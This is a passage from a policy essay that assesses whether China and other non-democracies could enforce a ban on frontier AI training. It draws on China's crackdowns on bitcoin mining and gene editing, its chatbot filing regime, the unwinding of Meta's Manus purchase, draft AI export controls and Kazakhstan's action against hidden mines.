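China could probably freeze its main AI developers' bank accounts or cut off their electricity, closing them as quickly as it closed the tutoring companies. Demand for better AI would remain, and anyone who could still supply it would face less competition. The effect of the closures would therefore depend on how much of the developers' work a small group could take over.

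A tutor dismissed by a large company can teach the same lesson the next day in a client's home, but a small AI developer cannot replace a large one so easily because it has far fewer chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% of its maximum), 16 of them would take roughly five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating DeepSeek-R1's training (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) would take them about 20 years.

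Improving an existing model can take much less compute. The same 16 chips could further train a model that anyone can download, using 1% of R1's compute, in about ten weeks. The treaty would require approval for this, but to enforce this, officials would have to find a cluster small enough to fit in an ordinary office. This work is more like home tutoring, and closing the large companies might push some of their engineers into it.

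Closing a large AI developer would also leave its chips behind. A tutoring company's most valuable assets were its teachers, and officials could not stop them from teaching privately. Chips are easier to control, provided that officials seize or seal them before someone else buys them. If officials closed only the companies, a lesser-known buyer could acquire enough of their chips to start another frontier training run.

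## Bans on technical work that can be hidden: bitcoin mining and gene editing

In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, an industry whose main assets were warehouses full of chips. The ban is the closest precedent for a halt on large-scale computing, and outsiders can roughly estimate how much mining survived. China's rules on editing human embryos restrict research rather than an industry, and a small team broke them for about two years before the public found out.

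### What miners need

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. In bitcoin mining, computers compete to add the next batch of transactions to a shared record by guessing numbers until one meets a set condition, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. Analysts measure a country's hashrate in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares the rewards.

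A miner needs specialised chips that are useless for most other work, a building that keeps them cool, and very cheap electricity. Chinese miners clustered in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan, where rivers produce surplus power in the rainy season. Some local governments gave them tax breaks and low electricity prices, often by labelling them data centres. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, put China's share of world mining at 75.5% in September 2019. By April 2021 it had fallen to about 46%.

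### Why Beijing acted, and who did the work

In May 2021 a State Council committee on financial stability called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading, and within weeks authorities in Inner Mongolia and parts of Sichuan were shutting mines. The National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) and ten other bodies issued detailed rules in September. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that officials objected to mining because it used a lot of energy, caused high carbon emissions and contributed little to the economy. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* linked trading to fraud, illegal fundraising and money laundering.

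The planning agency therefore had every reason to want mining gone, whereas it might support a ban on AI only reluctantly.

The notice made provinces responsible for the clean-up and left cities and counties to carry it out. Local governments had to block new mines immediately and phase out existing ones. Officials searched industrial parks, and data-centre operators had to sign pledges not to mine. Power companies were not allowed to supply mines. This included small hydropower stations with their own lines to a customer, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Banks had to recall loans to mines.

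Mines awaiting closure also had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia charged 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan. Businesses there normally paid 0.6 to 0.8 yuan for power. The surcharge made many mines unprofitable even if nobody closed them.

Beijing counted the ban on new mines when it assessed how well local governments saved energy, to discourage local officials from ignoring violations. Courts also helped by refusing to enforce mining contracts. After one contract dispute, a Beijing court alerted the planning authorities in Sichuan, and the mines involved were soon demolished. If courts treated AI contracts the same way, renting out chips for a forbidden training run would be risky because the owner could not sue for unpaid rent.

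The government continued its crackdown after the first wave of closures. In November 2021, the planning agency said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and on mining by state-owned bodies, according to China Daily's *China to tighten virtual currency mining regulation*. Some of the violators therefore belonged to the state. An unnamed industry insider told the state-run Global Times, in *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining*, that at least 80–90% of mining capacity had closed or moved abroad.

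### How much mining stopped

The best evidence that miners obeyed at first is that the world's total hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. Analysts can estimate the total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, so miners who hide their location do not distort it. Rauchs points out that the fall roughly matched China's share before the crackdown. Most Chinese miners evidently switched off their machines, at least for a few weeks.

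It is much harder to tell where the machines were running after that. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research centre, estimates miners' locations from the internet addresses they use to connect to their pools. Its partner pools add up the addresses by country and share only the totals. According to its *Methodology*, these pools covered between 32% and 38% of world hashrate, and most had been based in China. A miner who connects through a server in another country is counted in that country.

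On this measure, China's share was zero in July and August 2021 and 22.3% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes such a fast recovery as unlikely, because miners would have needed time to find or build suitable sites. It suggests that many had never left and had been hiding their location. Miners normally prefer a nearby server because a slow connection costs them some of their rewards. They probably accepted that loss right after the ban, then went back to Chinese servers as they grew more confident.

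The centre's figures imply that world hashrate grew from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 in September, a rise of 16, while the Chinese figure rose by 30. Unless miners elsewhere switched off many machines that month, at least 14 EH/s of the Chinese total was already running in August but was counted in other countries. That would be about 12% of the world total in August, when China's official share was zero. Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mining, together accounted for 9% that month.

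More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, part of Luxor, a company that sells mining hardware, software and financial services. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes its method as a weighted blend of data from mining pools, trade in mining machines, and use of the software that runs the machines (firmware). In the table, figures up to January 2022 are from Cambridge and later ones are from Hashrate Index.

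| Date | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 |
| March 2026 | 12.0% | 120 |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

The fall from 21% to 14% may be partly due to the change of method, so the table isn't reliable evidence of a steady decline. Hashrate Index's figures also combine private data with estimates, according to *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026), which makes them hard for outsiders to check. Another firm, CryptoQuant, put China's share at 15–20% in late 2025, above the 14.1% in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025).

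Sales of mining machines support the view that a lot of mining continued. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that the manufacturer Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. An unnamed source told Reuters that the figure passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Some buyers may have sent the machines abroad, but China's share of revenue would probably not have grown that much if nobody there were mining.

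The decline since October 2025 has two plausible causes. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, says that enforcement in Xinjiang has been reducing underground capacity. But the price of bitcoin had also fallen by about half, which made older machines unprofitable everywhere. Between October 2025 and June 2026, estimated hashrate fell by 21% in China and by 11% in the United States, where mining is legal. If the American decline reflects the market's effect in both countries, enforcement might account for about half of the Chinese decline. This comparison is loose, though, because American miners were also converting sites to AI.

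Even after this fall, China's estimated hashrate was nearly three times as high as in January 2022, although its share of the world total was much smaller. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so the number of machines and their power use may have grown much less. A long ban on AI training would face the same problem, because a hidden site of a given size could do more computation each year as chips improved.

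### Mining that officials knew about

Miners can spread their machines over many small sites and use power from outside the public grid, as the Cambridge researchers note. But concealment alone probably doesn't explain mining on the scale reported in Xinjiang. Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation* (2026) reports that a raid there in January 2026 took 400,000 machines offline, with a combined power use of 1.3 gigawatts. These figures come from one trade publication and need confirmation. If they are even roughly right, the mines were using as much power as a million H100s, and somebody at the power suppliers must have known.

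Local governments in China had reasons to tolerate bitcoin mines. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that mining used electricity the region could not send elsewhere, and that new projects were under construction. Other miners were renting space in data centres that investors had overbuilt. A county with an idle power station and an empty data centre gains from almost any tenant. Hashrate Index calls some of the Chinese mines "semi-tolerated".

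Occasionally an official did much more than tolerate mining. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He abused his power by arranging subsidies and electricity for a mining company between 2017 and 2021. He also had departments falsify reports to hide what the company was doing. Most of this happened before the national ban, and the bribes probably account for much of the sentence. Still, it is a clear case of a city's leader corrupting the electricity data that inspectors would rely on.

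Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) described rumours of police raids in October 2025, and in February 2026 eight Chinese authorities issued a new notice on virtual currencies. The notice requires regional authorities to close all remaining mines and holds them responsible if mining resumes, according to Fakti.bg's *China confirms ban on cryptocurrency transactions and mining*. The 2021 notice had already given the provinces that job, so China's leadership evidently thought they had not done it, though it had tolerated the results for more than four years.

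### Gene editing before and after He Jiankui

An experiment on human embryos is easier to hide than a large bitcoin mine, whose landlords, electricity suppliers and equipment dealers can notice the activity. The experiment needs only a laboratory, access to a fertility clinic and a few skilled people. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter embryos in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018, the first people known to have developed from edited embryos.

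In 2003 the Chinese health ministry's standards for fertility clinics banned genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction. Ethical guidelines from the same year let scientists study embryos for up to 14 days but not implant them in a womb. Neither document set out criminal penalties for violations.

Investigators from Guangdong province later found that the biophysicist had begun organising the project in 2016, raised the money privately and used a forged ethics approval. Eight couples volunteered, and one dropped out. The public learned of the experiment on 25 November 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. The biophysicist then announced the births in online videos. Several American researchers had heard about the plans beforehand, but none had made them public.

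He Jiankui wanted recognition for his gene-editing experiment, which might otherwise have stayed secret for much longer. A company secretly training an AI model would not want recognition for it.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues and confirmed that a third edited child had been born. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because no law dealt directly with what they had done. China's legislature filled that gap with Article 336-1 of the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021. Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo is now punishable by up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones.

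The new crime is implanting an edited embryo, and scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory if they follow the research rules. The law so far resembles a rule against releasing advanced AI more than a rule against developing it, and a rule against release would not satisfy people who think a sufficiently advanced model is dangerous before its release.

No further birth of a gene-edited child in China is publicly known. This is only weak evidence of compliance, given how the first births came to light and because an edited child looks like any other. But there are other reasons to think violations are rare. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment as soon as they heard of it, and a researcher who repeated it would risk prison for a result that would be hard to publish or sell. He Jiankui returned to laboratory work after leaving prison in 2022 and proposed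 new research on embryos, but promised not to implant any.

AI developers, by contrast, win the admiration of their colleagues and investors when they train a more capable model, and they could earn a fortune from it. A ban on building advanced AI would therefore have to rely more on the threat of prison than a ban on gene editing does. That threat might still be quite effective, because a frontier training run involves many more people than He Jiankui's experiment did, and any of them could report it.

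### How AI training compares

AI training is much closer to bitcoin mining than to gene editing in its use of chips and electricity, but it is harder to break into small pieces. Each mining machine works independently, so a miner loses little by spreading ten thousand machines across a hundred buildings. The chips in a large training run must keep exchanging results, which takes longer over long distances. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but it will be slower and take more engineering work.

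An AI site also costs much more to build than a mine. *Mining Faces AI Competition* (Frances, 2026) cites estimates that infrastructure costs $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt for mining and $8–15 million for AI. Mines can also use remote and unreliable sources of electricity because they can cope with power cuts that would be unacceptable for most AI services. Power cuts matter less for AI training, which a developer can pause and resume.

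These differences mean that a country would have far fewer AI sites to watch than bitcoin mines, but would have to catch nearly all of them. A site with 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest size that satellites reliably detect, could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about 12 days if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. The power reportedly cut off in the Xinjiang raid could have supplied about a hundred such sites.

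Chips would give the government its biggest advantage in enforcing an AI ban. Chinese miners live close to the factories that make their machines, and the authorities apparently did little to stop sales for years. Fakti.bg reports that the 2026 notice prohibits making mining equipment as well as using it. Advanced AI chips are much scarcer in China, so if police seized a company's chips, it could not easily buy more. But an AI chip may be doing permitted work, whereas a mining machine has only one use.

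Old bitcoin mines would not help a secret AI developer much. Their chips cannot train AI models, and In Bitcoin We Trust points out that an operating mine "does not automatically become a functioning AI data center". The power connection and the friendly local official might be more useful to the developer than the building.

Mining also moved quickly from China to other countries. Between April and August 2021, the American share of world hashrate rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. By December, total world hashrate had almost recovered. The Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that the ban made bitcoin's carbon footprint worse, because many of the relocated machines used dirtier power.

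AI developers could move their work abroad even faster than bitcoin miners did, since those who rent foreign chips have no hardware to ship. Travel bans on researchers would not prevent this, because an engineer in Hangzhou can start a training run in Malaysia without leaving the office. China would need help from the countries where the chips are to stop it. It had no such partners when it banned mining, and the United States welcomed the miners.

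## What China has enforced against its own AI companies

No public record shows China ordering its AI companies to stop training models, but it has made them alter chatbots before release and forced one start-up to undo a $2 billion sale. These cases are more direct evidence of whether China could enforce a ban than its crackdowns on tutoring and bitcoin mining, because a ban would involve many of the same companies and agencies. However, few of the orders required a leading developer to give up much.

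### Getting a chatbot approved

China's first rules on algorithms required little more than paperwork. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video feed, a company had to report a service within ten working days of launching it. The 2023 generative AI measures refer to the same procedure, so the written requirements changed little.

In practice the CAC added a second, much harder procedure for AI models that the public can use. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it in the first half of 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. It then submits a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and creates accounts so that officials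 can test the model before its release. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and tries again. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies. All the lawyers interviewed expected the tests to focus on content, since the measures require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values".

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Zhang, who developed the dynamic pyramid model, cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office. Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, wrote that regulators would not accept a registration until they were satisfied with the model, which made registration more like licensing. Each description may be accurate for different companies. A company that offers its own model to the public must complete a national filing, while one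 whose app calls a model that someone else has filed registers with the local office.

The number of national filings has grown quickly. The first two totals below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and the third comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest comes from a Cyberspace Administration of China notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

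| End of | Services filed in total | Average new filings a month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

Local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions by the end of October 2026.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how many models it has turned away. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and reapply, though this may take a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country and estimated that about 45% had completed a filing, which left roughly 168 without one. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to put them online, but even if none of those 60 had been filed, more than 100 other models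 had no filing either. Some of these were probably waiting for approval, and others may have been meant only for business customers.

The procedure has probably become easier since then. A lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering testing only high-risk models thoroughly. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs. The faster pace could also mean that more companies are applying or that the CAC has hired more testers.

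Filing gives the CAC power over a company that wants to sell a chatbot in China, because the company loses customers for as long as approval takes. It also gives the government a list of companies with public models, which would be a useful start for enforcing a ban. But the CAC tests a model only after the company has trained it. Its testers have experience finding forbidden answers, which takes different skills from measuring how dangerous a model's abilities are or how much compute was used to train it.

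### Apps and AI companions taken offline

The government does not have to pursue every small company itself. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered services based on the American chatbot ChatGPT. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) quotes the operator telling developers that the government had been tightening its rules and that the apps lacked the licences they needed to operate in China.

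The app store could do this because the resellers depended on it to reach customers. Bitcoin miners depended on power companies and banks in a similar way during the crackdown on mining. A company training a model in secret doesn't need an app store, so the equivalent for a training ban would be whoever rents out the chips or the building. The ban would be harder to enforce this way against a company that owns both.

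In 2026 the largest AI companies withdrew a popular feature. In April the CAC and four other bodies issued measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures apply to AI that imitates a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual partner. Providers must carry out safety assessments, take steps against addiction, and give extra protection to children and the elderly.

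In June, Tencent stopped letting users create such characters in its chatbot Yuanbao. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported in early July that ByteDance and Alibaba were about to do the same with Doubao and Qwen. Doubao is China's most popular chatbot, with more than 300 million users a month, according to *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* (The Decoder). *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes complaints from users who were losing long-term companions. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to save their conversations before it deleted them.

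The measures allowed AI companions that had the required safeguards, but three of China's most powerful technology companies went further than the rules required and removed the feature by the deadline. They may have had little to lose, which would make their obedience less impressive. UDN's *中國15日實施AI服務新規 豆包千問智慧體功能下架* cites an analysis in the Chinese financial press which found that chatting with these characters used a lot of computing power and brought in little money. Alibaba had already begun opening Qwen to businesses such as coffee chains and airlines, which was likely to be more profitable.

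ByteDance also stayed in the business, directing Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters. Moving the activity there may make it easier to comply with the new rules, and it keeps any trouble with regulators away from the company's main chatbot. The CAC's notice for September and October lists one newly filed humanlike service, so companies can still get such services approved.

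Local authorities have also acted against individual AI characters and assistants. In June, Shanghai's internet office announced the removal of more than 14,000 that broke the rules. The start-up MiniMax, for example, had been deleting some that helped people bet on sports. Each is a customised version of an existing service, so a company can delete thousands without losing a model or slowing work on the next one.

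### Whether any rule limits training

Some Chinese rules do cover how companies train their models. The most detailed is a national standard on the safety of generative AI services, in force since November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published it in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Before collecting training data from a source such as a website, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It must check another sample after collecting the data, and filter all the data before training begins.

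During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality. It must also check regularly for backdoors, hidden flaws that let someone else control the model. At least 90% of the answers in a test sample must contain none of the 31 listed risks.

These requirements don't limit a model's size or capability, so a company could meet all of them while using a hundred times as much compute as it used for its last model. The standard applies to companies that serve the public, and the letters GB/T in its number mark it as recommended, not mandatory. It gets most of its force from the filing procedure it is meant to support. Officials can check a model's answers through a test account, but they would need access to the company's data to check the 5% rule. CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely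 and replace their models so quickly.

Other rules restrict training more narrowly. The measures on humanlike services forbid training on sensitive data from users' conversations, but developers can train models without that data. The trial measures on ethics review come closer to regulating development itself, but no review committee is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run.

China regulates the data used to train AI models and the content they produce, but it apparently has no binding limit on how much compute a company may use or how capable its models may be. A ban would be a new kind of rule for Chinese regulators, though inspectors could use the records developers already have to keep about their data and tests.

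### Undoing the sale of Manus

China's most forceful known order to an AI company concerned the ownership of Manus, which makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Manus relies on Western large models rather than training its own. The company started in China, but in July 2025, two months after an investment round led by the American firm Benchmark, it closed its offices there and dismissed dozens of employees. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that it then moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators for approval, as Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports.

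Meta announced its purchase of the AI company Manus in December and completed it within days. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January. In March, regulators summoned Manus's two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for talks and later barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April, China's planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company under China's 2021 security review rules.

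It was unclear at first whether the order would work, because Manus employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices and Meta had built the technology into some of its products. Meta also said the purchase had been legal. Someone briefed on the planning agency's thinking told the *Financial Times* that a completed deal was hard to undo, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. This person thought the order was mainly meant to discourage similar deals and to give China leverage before a meeting between Xi and President Trump.

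The deal was nevertheless undone in about four months. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published in August, said the company would soon be independent again. To comply with regulations in certain jurisdictions, it would also delete data that some users had generated since 29 December, the day Meta announced the purchase. On 1 September the company said it was operating independently under its founding team, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

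China therefore enforced an expensive order against a company registered in another country and a buyer based in a third. The travel bans probably helped, since the founders of the start-up Meta had bought could no longer join it in Singapore, but neither company has publicly explained why it complied. The case is also relevant to Chinese developers who rent chips abroad, because the police can detain an engineer who uses those chips from China if they know about the training run.

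An order to stop training AI would be harder to enforce than the Manus order. Meta's ownership of Manus was public because Meta had announced it. Meta could return the company without destroying anything, and Manus went on developing its product. It is much harder to tell whether Meta kept what its engineers had learned while working with Manus. A training ban would have the same problem, since a developer can delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

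Chinese officials also had little reason to resist the Manus order. It kept a promising company out of American ownership, which suited both the planning agency and the commerce ministry. A training ban, by contrast, would require the planning agency to hold back an industry it is trying to build.

### Controls on exports and chips

Officials soon considered restricting the most advanced models as well. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. Officials also talked about making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could fund start-ups, according to the report, which AsiaOne carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). At a separate meeting in May,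 Chinese legal experts had proposed keeping the most sensitive models from public release or restricting them to use within China.

The draft rules that followed in October were milder. They would add 23 AI technologies, including language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters, to China's list of controlled exports. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the restrictions would cover core technology for models trained on "important data" and containing at least 2 trillion parameters (mostly weights), or ranking among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Chinese law defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

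Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both meet the size threshold, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and websites, and technology that is already open source would be exempt. Companies would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, though they might get it automatically if they owned the servers. The strictest ideas from the summer had disappeared or been postponed. The companies at those meetings had good reason to oppose these ideas because they make money from foreign customers, but the public record does not show whether the companies changed officials' minds.

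The list is still a draft, but its registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Companies must now register exports of the listed technologies, including deals they had started but not completed by then. They must also register changes that put a technology's Chinese owner under foreign control, as happened with Manus.

These are the first Chinese rules to single out models by size or rank, which a ban would also need to do. But neither threshold would work well for limiting training. A company could stay below the size threshold by cutting a model from 2 trillion parameters to 1 trillion and training it on twice as much text, which would take about the same compute. It also can't know in advance whether a model will rank in the world's top ten, because that depends on what its competitors release. A limit on compute would suit a ban better, because a company has to plan its compute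 before it starts training.

China has intervened more directly in the supply of compute. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The order was meant to help replace American chips with Chinese ones, which is a very different purpose from that of a ban. Still, the government was willing to limit its developers' choice of hardware while they were short of it. Reuters had reported that large Chinese companies had little interest in this chip, which would have made the order easier to obey.

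### How much the companies shape the rules

Zhang has described the government's approach to generative AI as a light touch. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* similarly argues that China and the United Arab Emirates have privacy and intellectual property laws but enforce them laxly, because promoting AI often takes precedence. The rapid growth in filings fits this view, as do the exemptions in the export draft and the final generative AI measures, which were more lenient than their draft.

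The pre-release tests and the Manus order are exceptions, and both serve goals the leadership has besides growth. The tests protect its control of political speech, and the order kept technology in Chinese hands. The order also did economic damage, because founders and foreign investors now know that China may reverse a sale even after a company has moved abroad. So the government will accept some damage to the AI industry for security. A ban would require the government to see AI development itself as the security threat.

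Local governments have their own reasons to be lenient. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, examines company constitutions, government contracts and policy documents. Cheng and Lim argue that local governments influence AI companies mostly by paying them to pursue national goals, and that they enforce rules selectively. Shenzhen sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year for AI research and model training. Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, attracted data centres from Tencent and Alibaba with cheap electricity and land.

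The examples of selective enforcement come from other uses of AI. In 2022 the city of Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who was liable for accidents. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of these taxis there, and one had hit a pedestrian, which led to new scrutiny of the safety rules. In Shenzhen, the delivery company Meituan flew commercial drones for about two years before the national aviation authority formally approved them. Both companies operated openly, with local permission. A training run might get the same treatment if a province wanted a successful AI company and national officials had not made clear what was forbidden.

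Cheng and Lim cite a study which found that, between 2007 and 2018, Chinese companies spent more on entertainment and donations when new local leaders took office. The companies were probably trying to build relationships before they needed favours.

Local governments' AI subsidies are small compared with what a frontier developer could earn, so paying a developer to stop, or withdrawing its subsidies if it didn't, would be a weak incentive to obey a ban. Even if Shenzhen gave its whole annual budget for AI research and training to one company, the money would cover only a thirtieth of the 15 billion yuan that a developer stood to gain from breaking a ban in the earlier example.

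Companies also help decide what the rules require. Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue that firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek shape the safeguards on AI through self-regulation and commercial strategy, according to Digital Watch's summary of their research, *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*. For example, Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped draft the national safety standard. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes technology companies in both China and the United States as regulators alongside central and local governments, and argues that they use local protectionism and differences between places to advance their interests.

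This cooperation probably explains part of the companies' good compliance record. A developer that helped write the tests knows how to pass them, and it wants approval so that it can sell its product. Companies that helped draft a ban could point out which limits an inspector could check. But they would also have a strong incentive to leave loopholes, such as a broad definition of research or an exemption for improving existing models. The government might not notice these loopholes, because it has fewer engineers with experience training frontier models.

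### What officials could threaten

Besides fining an AI company, Chinese officials can withhold approval for its chatbot, have its apps removed from stores, or make it harder to raise money. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that the securities regulator has been getting stricter with companies that list in Hong Kong through an offshore parent. That could matter a lot to a start-up whose investors expect to sell their shares on the stock market.

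The government may also control which foreigners can invest. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* repeats a report that Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance need official approval before they accept American money. That claim is second-hand, and Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* reports that a spokesman for the planning agency said the agency had never required technology companies to refuse foreign investment. Both statements could be true, because a company that needs approval may still get it.

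Such penalties could change a company's decision. In the earlier example, a developer stood to gain 15 billion yuan from a forbidden model and would lose 20 billion if punished. Officials detected only half of all violations, so its expected loss could never exceed 10 billion. If punishment also cost the developer a stock market listing worth another 20 billion, it would comply if officials acted on more than three-quarters of the violations they detected. Alibaba and Tencent are already listed, but the government could instead restrict their large shopping, games and cloud computing businesses. Founders have even more reason to be careful if they risk prison or a travel ban.

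The filing procedure would also make a forbidden model less profitable. A company could not openly offer it to the Chinese public without giving the CAC access, and officials could then ask when and where the company had trained it. But the company could use the model internally to write software or design its next product. It could also train a smaller, permitted model on the forbidden model's outputs and file only the smaller one. The CAC's current tests would probably not reveal where the smaller model got its abilities.

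## Russia, Kazakhstan, Iran and the Gulf states

China has a disciplined ruling party, a large regulatory staff and private AI companies that officials can summon to a meeting. Most other non-democracies lack at least one of these, so they might enforce a ban differently. Kazakhstan, Iran and Russia have all restricted bitcoin mining, mainly because they were short of electricity. Since the machines and the motive were much the same in all three cases, they allow a fairly direct comparison of how governments enforce a restriction on computing.

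### Kazakhstan's well-connected miners

Many of the Bitcoin miners leaving China in 2021 went to Kazakhstan for its cheap coal power. The country's share of world hashrate peaked at 18.3% that October, according to TRT World (2022). The Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023) reports that by the end of the year, miners were using more than 7% of Kazakhstan's generating capacity. Parts of the country had blackouts, and the national utility had to buy expensive electricity from Russia.

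The state got little in return. Nobody could legally exchange bitcoin for Kazakh currency, so most of the coins went to owners abroad. About 100 mining-related businesses had also joined a state technology hub whose tax breaks were meant to create high-tech jobs. Registered mines used more than 600 megawatts. The digital development minister estimated that unregistered mines, usually hidden inside other businesses, used more than 1,000 megawatts at their peak, so they probably used most of the industry's electricity.

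Some of these mines had powerful protectors. The activist Arman Shuraev noticed that a metals company's plant was using at least three times as much electricity as it should. The electricity supplier presumably had the same figures. An insider told Shuraev that someone was mining bitcoin there. The company's co-owner was the twin brother of the speaker of the lower house of parliament. A company lawyer later told a reporter that there was no such mine, but a worker pointed out the building it had been in.

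In January 2022, protests in Kazakhstan over fuel prices, corruption and living standards turned deadly, and within weeks the government had cut cryptocurrency miners off from the national grid. Registered mines were easy to cut off, and the energy ministry and the police sent out joint teams to find the others. In three days in February, the teams stopped 34 sites using a total of 202 megawatts, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. That was about a fifth of the power the minister estimated unregistered mines were using.

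According to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022), the Financial Monitoring Agency announced in March that another 106 mines had stopped, 55 voluntarily and 51 by force. The agency's list of people involved in mining included the chairman of a large power company and Bolat Nazarbayev, a brother of the former president. bne IntelliNews notes that the agency did not directly accuse Nazarbayev of mining illegally, but the authorities had arrested one of his nephews two days earlier. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was dismantling the Nazarbayev family's influence at the time.

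This is close to what selectorate theory predicts, since the government acted against these owners just as they were losing their place in the ruling coalition. But the power shortage was also at its worst that winter, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

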